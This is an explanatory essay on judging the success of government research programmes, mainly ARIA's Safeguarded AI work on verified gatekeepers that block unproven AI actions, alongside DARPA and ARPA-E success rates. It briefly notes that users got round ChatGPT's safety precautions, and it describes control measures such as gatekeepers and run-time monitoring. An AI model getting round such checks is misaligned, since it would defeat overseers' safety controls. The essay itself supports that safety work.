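# How to judge whether government programmes for guaranteed-safe AI are succeeding

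## What are ARPA-style programmes, and what is guaranteed-safe AI?

An ARPA-style programme is a time-limited research programme with an ambitious goal, run by a director who is free to choose, change and stop projects. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Department of Defense founded in 1958. Guaranteed-safe AI aims to give an AI system a quantitative, mathematical guarantee of safe behaviour, whereas most current practice relies on testing. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) combines the two in its Safeguarded AI programme, which funds researchers to make such guarantees practical.

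### The ARPA model

The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, and ARPA's founders gave the new agency the job of sparing the United States further surprises of that sort. It added "Defense" to its name in 1972 and became DARPA. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, put its spending on outside research at about $3 billion a year, with roughly 100 programme managers in charge. Admirers credit it with a part in the internet and GPS, and other departments have copied it. The Department of Energy's version, ARPA-E, got its first money in 2009. (ARPA-E's "programme director" does roughly the job of DARPA's "programme manager".)

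Azoulay and colleagues find that the two agencies share four features: organisational flexibility, programmes that directors design themselves, discretion in choosing projects, and active management.

DARPA and ARPA-E are flexible mostly because they lack constraints that other agencies have. They have few layers of management, and the head of ARPA-E reports directly to the Secretary of Energy. Both can hire people outside civil-service rules, usually for a single term of three to five years. They can also write unusual contracts, which lets a DARPA manager put millions of dollars into a research team very quickly.

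A new director at ARPA-E has to invent a programme, which can take 18 months of a 36-month contract. The director talks to researchers and companies, looks for a technical gap that a focused investment might close, and pitches a programme to the agency's leaders, who accept it or ask for more thought. An accepted programme might provide $30 million for ten teams. Programmes often have a numerical target. For GRIDS, a 2010 programme on storing electricity for the grid, applicants had to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Physics Today's *Grid-scale battery research flows with ARPA-E support* put the cost of lead-acid batteries, the standard technology, at $400 to $600. Twelve projects pursued the target, according to ARPA-E's *Grid-Scale Renewable Energy Storage* (2012).

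Most public funders choose projects by peer review, in which experts score the proposals and those with the best average scores tend to win. Reviewers tend to mark down novel ideas, which ARPA-style agencies exist to fund. DARPA's managers can therefore choose projects without outside reviewers. ARPA-E collects reviews, but its directors can and do overrule them. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney found that about half of the projects ARPA-E funded between 2009 and 2015 would have been rejected on average review score alone.

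Programme directors pick projects that are unlikely to succeed, then watch them closely. Teams report every quarter, and directors revise budgets, deadlines and milestones (results agreed in advance and due by a set date). At ARPA-E, budgets and timelines were more likely to grow than to shrink, but projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early. DARPA has alternated between two approaches. In the 1960s and 1990s, its managers backed good people and wrote broad calls for ideas. Under two of the agency's heads, George Heilmeier (1975–1977) and Tony Tether (2001–2008), it relied on go/no-go milestones, which decide whether funding continues.

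The record of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a reasonable argument against all this supervision. The institute lets the scientists it funds change direction as they like, and they publish more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants fix the aims in advance. Azoulay and colleagues answer that in an ARPA agency the director does the exploring, by choosing the programme and its projects. That seems right as a description, though it means the agency depends heavily on a few hires, as they acknowledge. They also suspect that the four features work much better together than separately, which nobody had tested when they wrote.

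### One programme, from pitch to end

DARPA still puts every proposed programme through eight questions that Heilmeier devised. Slightly reworded from DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, they are:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what changes if you succeed?
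5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What are the midterm and final exams?

The eighth question is the most valuable for anyone judging a programme from outside, because the director has to commit to an answer before the results exist.

DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, XAI, shows what the answers can look like. DARPA formulated it in 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a website for the programme's software tools. The aim was AI that could explain itself to its users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to pursue activity the software has flagged. Existing methods fell short because the most accurate ones, deep neural networks, were also the hardest to explain, while decision trees were easy to explain but less accurate.

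Gunning and Aha describe three new strategies in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Researchers could alter deep networks so that they learn features a person would recognise. They could start from models with a readable structure. Or they could treat any model as a black box, watch how its outputs change with its inputs, and infer a simpler model that behaves in about the same way.

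DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), on 10 August 2016. The next day, the programme manager presented the scope, evaluation and milestone schedule to prospective applicants (Gunning, 2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). They had until 1 November to apply. DARPA funded eleven teams to build systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Of the eleven, five worked on data analysis, three on autonomous machines and three on both, so the funding covered different problems as well as different techniques. Work began in May 2017, with a first phase of 18 months and a second of 30.

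The Naval Research Laboratory served as the outside examiner. The exams were experiments on people, because the value of an explanation depends on what it does for the person who receives it. Users performed a task with an AI system that gave full explanations, partial explanations or none, and with a standard system that could not explain itself. Experimenters assessed whether users were satisfied, understood the system, did the task better and trusted the system when they should. The first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018, about a year and a half into the programme.

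This design is careful, but each team picked its own test problem in the first phase, so the teams' marks are hard to compare. GRIDS applicants, by contrast, all had the same price target.

### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a system meets a written specification. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A very small case is a program that computes the absolute value of a whole number, which is the number with any minus sign removed. Here is one, adapted from the beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover:

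```
method Abs(n: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  if n < 0 { r := -n; } else { r := n; }
}
```

The line beginning with "ensures" is the specification, which requires that the result r is never negative. The proof has two cases, one for each branch. If n is below zero, then r is −n, which is positive. Otherwise r is n, which is zero or more. These cases cover every integer, so the property always holds. Testing the program on a billion numbers would show only that it holds for those numbers.

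The proof covers only that property. Dafny would also accept a program body that always returns 0, since zero is not negative. To rule this out, the programmer has to add to the specification that r equals either n or −n, so that only the absolute value passes.

The proof also rests on assumptions. One is that integers can be any size, which is true in Dafny but not on a processor. In the common 32-bit format, the lowest number is −2,147,483,648. Its positive counterpart does not fit, so on most machines the same calculation gives a negative answer. The proof is still correct, but it does not apply to those machines. Engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the hardware, software and assumptions that must be right for a proof to hold in practice.

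A failed proof is harder to interpret than a successful one. The program may be wrong, or the prover may have been unable to verify a correct program. The Dafny guide warns that it can be difficult to tell which.

### World model, specification, verifier

Absolute value is a property of a program's output. Safety usually concerns what happens afterwards, out in the world, and so a proof of safety needs some mathematics about the world. This is the main thing that guaranteed-safe AI adds to ordinary verification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed-safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

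- The **world model** is a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI acts. Given an output from the AI, it yields what would happen next. It has to handle ordinary probabilities and also "Knightian" uncertainty, where nobody can honestly put a probability on the possibilities.
- The **specification** states which effects are acceptable, in terms that the world model can express. Ideally it reflects a collective decision about how much risk society will bear.
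- The **verifier** produces the guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI argue that it is needed because testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before releasing it, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

The strongest kind of guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification. A weaker kind is a sound upper limit on the probability that it will not, and weaker still is an estimate of that limit which gets closer to the truth the longer the computer runs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. When Dalrymple planned Safeguarded AI, he accepted methods from level 7 up.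 At level 7, the estimate is certain to be right only in the limit of infinite computing time. A programme could therefore meet its own definition of success without producing any proof of the kind in the Dafny example.

The numbers also depend on how accurate the world model is. Suppose a proof shows that a system stays safe for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong about the real world with probability at most ε at each step. Then the real system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 and each step takes a minute, the probability of staying safe for a day is at least about 87 per cent.

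### The gatekeeper

A power grid makes all this more concrete. Its operators have to match supply to demand continuously, a job that cost £7 billion in Britain in 2022/23, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). Imagine that a neural network does it, deciding from minute to minute how much each power station and battery supplies. The world model would contain equations for how the grid's frequency moves when supply and demand differ, the capacity of each line, and the range of wind and demand to expect. The specification might be that the chance of the frequency leaving the band between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz in the next hour stays below one in a million. (The figures are only for illustration.)

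Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed to put a gatekeeper between such a controller and the grid. A gatekeeper is a verified system that lets an AI's action through only if the action is shown to meet the specification. In outline, it works like this:

1. The controller proposes an action, such as discharging a battery.
2. An AI searches for an argument that the action meets the specification, and writes the argument down as a proof certificate.
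3. A small, simple program checks the certificate against the world model and the specification.
4. If the certificate passes, the action goes ahead. If it fails, a backup controller takes over, which runs the grid less efficiently but comes with stronger guarantees.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to trust, or even understand, the controller or the AI that searches for the proof. People instead need to trust the checker, which is small enough to verify, and the world model and specification, which they have to audit.

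This depends on certificates being much easier to check than to find, and in some cases they are. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan, Ammann accepts that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. An alternative is to find a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the grid, like the height of a marble in a bowl. The number is zero at the steady state and positive everywhere else. If it falls with every step the grid can take, the grid must head back towards the steady state. Finding such a function by hand may be hopeless for a complicated system, so researchers train a neural network to represent one. The checker only has to confirm that the number always falls.

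One option is to check each action as it comes up. The other is to verify the whole controller before it is switched on, which avoids delays in operation but can mean covering an exponential number of cases. Dalrymple wanted to explore both, and to keep some run-time monitoring either way, because the guarantee no longer holds if the real grid behaves in ways the model does not allow.

### Who is paying, and why the verdict is hard

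The rest of this discussion is mostly about Safeguarded AI, a public programme sponsored by ARIA. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59m. The programme has run since mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027.

That leaves little time for results to show. ARPA-E projects often last three years, and Azoulay and colleagues point out that a new design for an energy storage device could be a tremendous success and still make no visible difference to the market for decades. Physics Today reported that when ARPA-E was five years old, it was funding 21 grid-battery technologies, and four of the recipients had spawned companies. Evaluators could count those companies, but it was too early to tell whether the programme would put cheap batteries on the grid.

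Large successes are also rare, and one success can make up for many failures. A string of failures is therefore weak evidence that an agency is doing badly, and no one can measure, in time for the next budget, how often it finds one-in-a-thousand ideas. A single programme provides even less evidence.

The goals can also change during a programme. ARIA has already redirected Safeguarded AI, largely towards tools and cybersecurity, because AI advanced faster than its planners expected. The ARPA model gives directors the freedom to do this, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether they have sensibly changed the goals or quietly given up on them.

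## What should count as success?

To tell a sensible change of goal from a quiet retreat, an outsider has to know what the goal was. People use "success" for at least four different outcomes of a research programme:

1. Technical result: a project passes its stated test.
2. Adoption: a real user puts the result to work.
3. Wider use: people whom the programme never funded use the result or build on it.
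4. Changed requirements: engineers, regulators or AI developers begin to demand something they did not demand before.

One example is SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to distant servers. One bug in SSH software can give an attacker control of millions of machines. In its May 2026 cybersecurity call for proposals, ARIA suggests building a version with a proof that no message from the network can corrupt the program's memory, and that nobody can get a session without logging in properly. If the proof passes and hired attackers fail to break the software, ARIA has a technical result. If a water company installs the software, it has been adopted. Wider use might mean that a free operating system ships it to people who have never heard of ARIA. Requirements would change if, say, regulators stopped accepting remote-access software without such a proof.

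A programme can achieve its technical result without producing a practical replacement for existing software. Large parts of miTLS, an implementation of the protocol that protects web traffic, have been proved correct. But according to ARIA, making such software fast and complete enough to replace the servers companies run today is still an open problem.

DARPA's HACMS programme got further. It used formal methods to protect military vehicles from hackers, and its software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew. Yet years later ARIA still describes formal methods as too slow, too expensive and too dependent on experts for broad use. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel that HACMS used, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly a line a day for each person. A successful demonstration does not reduce the amount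 of work a proof takes, which must fall before formal methods can be used more widely.

The four outcomes need not arrive in order, either, so it is better to score them separately than to treat them as successive stages. Azoulay and colleagues note that the price target in GRIDS, ARPA-E's grid-storage programme, became the battery industry's de facto benchmark. That change in what engineers aim for would count as a success even if no GRIDS battery had ever reached the price. The evidence for it is thin, though, as they cite one trade article, about a company that got below the target.

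### What ARIA is aiming for

In 2024, Safeguarded AI set out to achieve the most ambitious kind of changed requirement, a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. ARIA has since decided that an international consensus is unlikely to come in time, and now aims to make society more resilient instead.

In her May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan, Ammann defines success "in the narrow sense" as producing credible proof points before the programme ends. These are applications that show AI-assisted formal methods working on consequential systems, plus a toolkit that makes them possible. This is a technical result that does not require any users. She does not say how many proof points would be enough or who has to find them credible.

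She also describes three ways in which the programme could have an impact:

- Direct impact comes from verified products in the fields that ARIA funds, starting with cybersecurity. Real users should be able to compare these with what they have now. But a user who evaluates a product has not adopted it, so on a strict reading this is still a technical result.
- Ecosystem impact is wider use. Researchers, startups and AI labs would build on the open-source toolkit after the programme ends. Ammann expects the most consequential applications to come this way, which puts them beyond the reach of any review held in 2027.
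- Discursive impact means changing what engineers, AI safety researchers and standards bodies believe is achievable. It comes close to changed requirements but stops short, because a regulator can believe that proofs are feasible and still not ask for any.

Adoption has no pathway of its own, even though ARIA's cybersecurity call, issued the same month, describes adoption by infrastructure operators and similar users as "the programme's ultimate test of success". Safeguarded AI could therefore finish in 2027 with several impressive proofs but no users, which would be a success by Ammann's narrow definition and a failure by the call's test.

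The stricter test is right for the cybersecurity projects, because software has to be installed to protect anyone. But the call accounts for only £20m, and it would be harsh to judge mathematicians designing modelling languages by whether a water company has installed anything by 2028.

### Nine criteria, and who can check them

ARIA is more specific about individual projects. It will judge each team that builds secure software on nine criteria, which the table below paraphrases. The other two columns give an assessment of how far someone outside ARIA could apply each criterion.

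| ARIA's criterion | What an outsider could check | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The target is important to security | How many other systems depend on it | How much risk it would remove |
| The specification is precise and complete | Precision, by reading it | Completeness |
| The threat model is realistic | Which attacks it covers | Whether real attackers would stick to those |
| The formal claim is strong, broad and machine-checkable | Whether the proof passes | Whether the claim was worth proving |
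| The limits of the proof and its assumptions are clear | Whether the team lists them | Whether the list leaves anything out |
| The system survives red-teaming and security review | Successful attacks, if ARIA publishes the reports | How good the attackers were |
| AI materially expands what the team can do | Staff time and computing costs, if the team discloses them | What the team could have done without AI |
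| The system is practical, fast, maintainable and deployable | Speed, if the software is available to test | Ease of maintenance |
| The path to adoption is credible | Named partners and signed agreements | Nearly everything else |

The proof is the easiest thing to check, because ARIA requires teams to publish all their specifications and proofs. But an outsider could confirm a proof without learning whether the AI had become safer. For example, another of ARIA's suggested targets is a system that forces every output of an AI model through a chain of safety checks. The proof would establish that no output can skip the chain but, as ARIA acknowledges, not that the checks catch anything.

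The targets will also change every eight weeks, when each team chooses a new one in discussion with ARIA, which has to approve it. This is sensible when AI is improving so quickly, but a team that helps set its own targets will probably meet many of them. Evaluators should record each target when the team starts work on it.

None of the nine criteria measures whether anyone has adopted what the teams produce. The last two concern the prospects for adoption, which are all that ARIA can assess while the teams are still working, so an outsider has to check later whether adoption happened.

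### The argument over short-term measures

People disagree about how long to wait before judging a programme's success. Evaluators usually count what they can get quickly, such as patents, papers and early sales. Azoulay and colleagues argue that these measures suit ARPA-style agencies badly because they miss the rare, slow successes that justify such agencies.

If one project in a thousand transforms an industry, and projects succeed or fail independently, a programme with twelve projects, like GRIDS, has a 98.8 per cent chance of producing no such result. With a director twice as good at finding such projects, the chance would still be 97.6 per cent, so nobody could tell the two directors apart by waiting for a breakthrough. Patents are numerous enough to allow a comparison, but they mostly reflect typical projects, and the case for the agency rests on exceptional ones.

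The objection is that the public funded ARPA-E to improve the energy system, not to produce patents. The agency's statutory goals, as set out in the terms of the National Academies' latest evaluation, include cutting energy imports and emissions, improving efficiency and making energy infrastructure more reliable. Yet its defenders mostly cite intermediate measures. The Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026) supports its case for ARPA-E with 173 companies, 1,240 patents and 468 technology licences. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) announced the National Academies' findings in August 2026. Its main evidence is that companies with an ARPA-E award went on to get more patents and more funding than companies the agency had turned down. That evidence does not measure changes in energy imports or emissions.

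This objection seems correct, even if breakthroughs are rare. If patent counts are too crude to show that ARPA-E has failed, its supporters cannot cite them as evidence that it has succeeded. The defence that it is too early to tell also becomes less convincing as a programme gets older. After 17 years of ARPA-E, the committee behind the 2026 evaluation still had to ask the agency to measure its broader impacts better, including what it learned from projects that missed their milestones.

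Intermediate measures are still useful when they relate to a particular outcome. The new evaluation found that about 40 per cent of ARPA-E grants led other companies to try to replicate the technology, according to Grist. That is reasonable evidence that wider use has at least begun. Further funding is weaker evidence, because investors can be wrong and can leave. ARPA-E's $4 billion of grants has led to more than $20 billion of it. A technology can also fail to reach users for reasons unrelated to the research. Natron Energy, which had an ARPA-E grant to develop sodium-ion batteries, announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024, but could not find investors for it and shut down in 2025. Grist blames the change of government, which dampened investors' interest in electric vehicles.

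ARIA has the same gap between its purpose and what it measures. The agency promises in its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) to measure its success by the "lives, industries, and communities transformed". Its objectives for the year were to launch seven programmes (it launched eight), set up processes for managing them, and run its operations well. It also reports responding to 96 per cent of quarterly reports within 30 working days. These are reasonable things for a three-year-old agency to track, but none is one of the four outcomes.

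ARIA is adding interim measures of community, capability and capital (Grove, 2026, *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*). The capability measure, which tracks whether new technologies are emerging, could capture technical results. The other two cover conditions that might help later. ARIA's Pippy James told Grove that an impact like DARPA's "should be obvious". She may be right, but even DARPA's credit for the internet, its most famous success, is open to argument. The research-policy writer Terence Kealey points out that Paul Baran and Donald Davies developed the technique on which the internet depends while working outside DARPA.

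### Writing the test down first

The remedy is to write down four things before the results arrive: the level of outcome, the test, the date and the judge. For the SSH software, the entries might look like this:

| Level | Test | Date | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical result | The published proof passes the checker, and the final red-team report records no successful attack within the threat model | 30 November 2027 | An engineer with no ARIA funding |
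| Adoption | An organisation outside the team has run the software in live service for three months | 30 November 2028 | A security researcher, after confirming it with the user |
| Wider use | Five organisations with no ARIA funding use the software, or have built products on it | End of 2030 | The same researcher, from public records |
| Changed requirements | A regulator or standards body requires machine-checked proofs for some class of remote-access software | End of 2034 | A lawyer who works on technical standards |

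The thresholds are only examples, but some of the dates have a basis. The cybersecurity projects end in November 2027. If a team has taken no steps towards commercial use or deployment within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or make the team release the work openly. A year is therefore a fair time to allow for finding a first user. The last date is ten years after Safeguarded AI began, which fits the "decadal timescales" ARIA's founding chief executive mentions in its *Corporate Plan 2025* (2025).

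"Transition", DARPA's usual word for success, would be a poor test here because it can mean that somebody has only agreed to develop a technology further, without yet using it.

It is hard to find an impartial judge, because the people who know enough tend to have a stake in the result. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, created HACMS when she was at DARPA. Few people are better qualified to assess her agency's Safeguarded AI programme, but she should not be the only one to do it. ARPA-E paid the National Academies to evaluate it. The National Academies disclosed that one committee member advised an investment firm with stakes in ARPA-E-funded companies, and that another managed staff who had ARPA-E funding. They said they could find nobody else with equivalent expertise and no conflict. Disclosure helps, and so does a test that requires little judgement.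 Almost anyone competent can report whether a checker accepts a proof, but only a judge whom everybody trusts can settle whether a programme has produced "credible proof points".

When a programme changes its goals, predictions about the old goals should stay on the list. In 2024, an observer of Safeguarded AI could have predicted that, by the end of 2027, the leading AI developers would agree to run powerful systems only behind gatekeepers. ARIA has dropped that aim, perhaps wisely, and the prediction will probably fail. It should still be listed, alongside new predictions for the cybersecurity work with their own dates.

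## How often do ARPA-style programmes succeed?

Published success rates for ambitious research programmes and similar efforts range from 12 per cent to 86 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers defined success and where they started counting. Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the share of comparable past cases that succeeded, and it is easy to pick a figure that measures something else.

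### DARPA's missing rate

DARPA's record is the obvious one to check, since the other agencies copied it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to measure how often DARPA's programmes achieve transition, the hand-over of a technology to a user or another developer. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) covers 150 programmes that DARPA successfully completed between the 2010 and 2014 financial years. GAO could not give a reliable rate because DARPA had defined and assessed transition inconsistently. Even a reliable rate would have excluded any programmes that DARPA cancelled.

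One of the disagreements was over a DARPA project on biofouling, the growth of algae and barnacles on ships. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported that DARPA called the project a transition because the work had gone on to further development, while GAO called it a non-transition because the funding had ended. Both labels are defensible, since the Department of Defense (DoD) had no standard definition of a transition and each of its agencies could use its own. In a sample of ten, relabelling one project changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

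GAO picked ten of the programmes at random to find out what helps a technology to transition, and it found four factors. Two were usually visible at the start: military or commercial demand for the technology, and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. The other two appeared once work was under way: collaboration with potential buyers or other partners, and the achievement of clearly defined technical goals. Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of four factors, but it is plausible that demand helps, and an outsider can check for it when a programme starts.

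GAO recommended that DARPA assess its transition plans at milestone reviews, give its managers more training in transition, and publish more technical data from completed programmes. DoD partly agreed with the first two and rejected the third, then carried out none of them. Officials said that DARPA's director already joined discussions of transition throughout a programme, and that tailored training suited managers who stay only a few years. DoD's position has some merit, because a manager who has to produce a customer at every review will tend to choose projects that already have customers. But the decision not to publish more data left outsiders still without the records they need to judge DARPA.

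### What a 70 per cent rate can hide

Two years earlier, GAO had collected much higher rates in *Defense Technology Development* (2013), which covers 20 DoD programmes that exist to move technology to military users. The programmes that could supply a rate reported that between 56 and 86 per cent of their projects had transitioned, with an average above 70 per cent.

These programmes mostly start with fairly mature technology. DoD grades maturity by "technology readiness levels", from 1 (researchers have observed the basic principles) to 9 (the system has proved itself in real missions). At level 6, a prototype works in a realistic setting. Many of the programmes require level 6 or higher before they fund a project, and one of them, Foreign Comparative Testing, starts at level 8 because it tests equipment that other countries have developed. An agency exploring what is possible should expect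 a lower rate.

Maturity does not explain the differences among the 20 programmes, though. The Navy's Future Naval Capabilities has the highest rate, 86 per cent, and accepts technology at level 3. The Army's Rapid Equipping Force has the lowest, 56 per cent, and seeks technology at level 6. The differences probably have more to do with where the technology goes. The Rapid Equipping Force sent seven of its nine recent successes straight to troops in the field. The Navy programme sends nearly all of its successes to acquisition programmes, the offices that develop and buy weapons, where a technology can stay for years.

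The Navy is unusual because it checked whether products were used after it handed them to acquisition programmes. Its Future Naval Capabilities programme, which had the best transition rate, delivered 155 products to acquisition programmes between 2006 and 2011. When GAO reported, 21 per cent had reached the fleet, 35 per cent were still with the acquisition programmes, and 44 per cent had failed to deploy. About a third of the products whose fate was settled were therefore in use, which is a rather ordinary adoption rate.

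SwampWorks, a Navy programme for high-risk ideas, is closer in spirit to an ARPA and reported a 75 per cent transition rate. But it counts a project as a success if the work shows that an idea is feasible and someone else in the Navy's research system takes it further. Of the 56 transitions it reported for 2010 to 2012 (including those from a companion scheme for experiments), only 13 went to acquisition programmes and none went directly to the field. If the 75 per cent rate held in those years, about 17 per cent of projects reached an acquisition programme.

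Every programme in this comparison reported its own success rate, using its own definition of success. Most stopped tracking projects when the funding ended or soon after. GAO asked DoD to make them all track what became of their technology, but DoD declined because following hundreds of projects would take too much work. That objection is fair, but the Navy had managed to do this for 155 products.

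### When the auditors did the counting

GAO itself assessed outcomes for the Rapid Innovation Program, which Congress created to get new technology, mostly from small businesses, into military use. Projects could normally receive up to $3 million and last up to two years. GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015) covers all 52 projects that were due to finish by July 2014. Contractors had completed 44, and 22 of those had transitioned to an acquisition programme, another military user, a prime contractor or the commercial market. That is 50 per cent of the completed projects, or 42 per cent of all 52.

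Of the 22 projects that did not transition, 12 had demonstrated their technology but had no committed user. Four needed more development or testing, and six were uncompetitive or failed to meet requirements. So 34 of the 44 projects, or 77 per cent, arguably achieved a technical result, though only half transitioned. Officials blamed several of the failures to transition on changing priorities, including the end of missions in Iraq and Afghanistan. One Navy project to filter out radio interference had an interested partner that could not get funding.

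Ten of the Navy's 17 completed projects transitioned, compared with three of the Army's ten. The Army had let its researchers choose the topics, while the Navy had mostly asked the people who buy weapons what they needed. The difference fits GAO's finding about demand, but with so few Army projects it could also be chance.

A later count looks slightly better. DoD's *Defense Rapid Innovation Fund, Assessment of Program Effectiveness* (2020) gives a transition rate of 57 per cent for 670 awards from 2011 to 2016. However, this includes awards that DoD still expected to transition, and DoD was assessing its own programme. The sales figures are more persuasive, because a customer's decision to buy a product is decent evidence of adoption. An investment of nearly $1.4 billion led to $2.4 billion of sales to the military and $410 million to other customers.

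### A list of successes and a list of everything

*Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001), a Potomac Institute study under contract to DARPA, found at least 124 unclassified DARPA products that had reached the military over forty years, about three a year. To count, a product had to be in a fielded system or a major development programme, and DARPA had to have played a substantial part in it.

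The team did not compile a matching list of failures, so we can't calculate a success rate from the figure of 124. DARPA did extremely well if it started 200 programmes in that time, but much less well if it started 2,000. We also can't judge ARPA-E's success rate from the 173 companies its supporters cite without a total to compare them with.

Richardson's team calculated a success rate for a single year by following 18 programmes that DARPA began in 1991, whether or not they succeeded. Twelve of them, or 67 per cent, transitioned. The team's earlier list of products from the 1990s had missed half of these successes, because DARPA's managers leave after a few years, its records were poor, and companies often didn't mention that DARPA had paid for the early work.

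This is better evidence than the list, but the 1991 programmes may have been easier than usual to transition. Nine of the 18 were "insertion" programmes, whose main purpose was to get a product into use, or consortia in which companies shared the cost. Seven of these transitioned, compared with five of the other nine. The successes were also modest. On a three-level scale of impact, Richardson's team put eight of the twelve at the lowest level and none at the highest.

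Richardson compares the 67 per cent with commercial research, using figures that Stevens and Burley published in 1997. These show how much a success rate depends on where the counting starts:

| Starting point | Share that became commercial successes |
|---|---|
| Raw ideas | 0.03% |
| Ideas | 0.3% |
| Small projects | 0.83% |
| Significant developments | 11% |
| Major developments | 25% |
| Product launches | 59% |

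Every row covers the same products. Companies discard most of their ideas early, so the success rate is higher the later counting starts. Richardson placed DARPA's programmes between "significant" and "major" developments, which implies an expected rate of 18 to 25 per cent, and concluded that DARPA was doing at least a credible job. That conclusion depends heavily on the placement, because a 67 per cent success rate would be unremarkable for product launches but extraordinary for small projects.

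### A programme that counted its failures

The US Advanced Technology Program shared the cost of risky industrial research with companies. It was not an ARPA-style programme, since companies proposed their own projects in competitions, but its records are unusually useful because they include the disappointing projects.

The Advanced Technology Program (ATP) made 768 awards between 1990 and September 2004, and 77 ended early, according to its report *Reasons for Terminating ATP Projects*. That 10 per cent is a poor measure of the programme's failure rate. Only 14 per cent of the 77, about eleven projects, ended for lack of technical progress. More than half ended for business reasons, such as a new strategy or a new owner, and about four stopped because they had succeeded ahead of schedule. Some of the later awards would still have been running in 2004 and could still have failed.

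Many projects also ran to the end and achieved little. The Advanced Technology Program gave each completed project up to four stars, based on how much knowledge it had created, how far that knowledge had spread, and how much progress the company had made towards selling something. Among the first 100 completed projects, 12 earned four stars, 33 earned three, 27 earned two, and 28 earned one or none. The programme considered three stars or more a strong performance, which gives a success rate of 45 per cent. If a tenth of awards end early and count as failures, the rate falls to about 40 per cent.

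The success rate for the first 50 of these projects depends heavily on how success is defined. Ruegg's *Taking a Step Back* found that 39 (78 per cent) had a product or process on the market or expected one shortly, and 32 (64 per cent) already had one, but only eight (16 per cent) were top performers overall. Some companies had sold a few units for testing, and several made small sales before running out of cash.

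### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. These are the main candidates so far:

| Cases | Meaning of success | Rate | Who assessed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects in DoD transition programmes | Hand-over to a user or, in some programmes, to another developer | 56–86% | The programmes, as reported by GAO |
| 155 products from Future Naval Capabilities | In use by the fleet | 21%, with 35% undecided | The Navy |
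| 44 completed Rapid Innovation projects | Hand-over to a user or prime contractor, or commercial availability | 50% | GAO |
| 670 Rapid Innovation awards | Transition to military use, achieved or expected | 57% | DoD |
| 18 DARPA programmes begun in 1991 | Use in a fielded system or major development programme | 67% | Richardson, under contract to DARPA |
| 100 completed Advanced Technology Program projects | Four stars | 12% | The programme |
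| The same 100 projects | Three or four stars | 45% | The programme |

The adoption test suggested earlier for ARIA's SSH software was three months of live service outside the team by late 2028. The average of over 70 per cent for DoD's transition programmes is a poor starting point for estimating the chance of passing, because handing a prototype to a test centre can count towards it. The Navy's 21 per cent measures an outcome much closer to the test. The Navy's products had a likely customer from the beginning, which suggests a lower figure for ARIA, although software is quicker to install than a submarine part, which would raise it. The Rapid Innovation projects are similar in length to ARIA's, but every project that GAO reviewed had also named a potential user when it started.

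No class matches on everything. It seems best to match the outcome first, because the rate for a different outcome isn't what the forecaster wants to predict, and then to match starting maturity and the amount of time as closely as possible. A forecaster should also choose the class before looking at its rate, because someone who has already seen rates of 21, 50 and 70 per cent will probably judge the cases that support their existing view to be the most comparable.

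A success rate also depends on whether it counts projects or programmes. Suppose a programme funds twelve projects, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of transition, and evaluators call the programme a success if at least one project transitions. The chance that all twelve fail is 0.8¹², or about 7 per cent, so the programme has about a 93 per cent chance of success. An agency could truthfully report either 20 per cent or 93 per cent. Richardson's 67 per cent is for programmes and GAO's 50 per cent is for projects, so comparing them does not show that DARPA was better at transition.

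### How much a small sample can tell

There are usually few closely matched cases, so a success rate calculated from them is imprecise. The 22 transitions out of 44 in the Rapid Innovation Program illustrate how to measure that imprecision.

If each project independently had the same unknown chance r of transition, 44 projects would produce 44r transitions on average, with a standard deviation of √(44r(1 − r)). A standard 95 per cent interval for r contains every value for which the actual result, 22, lies within 1.96 standard deviations of that average.

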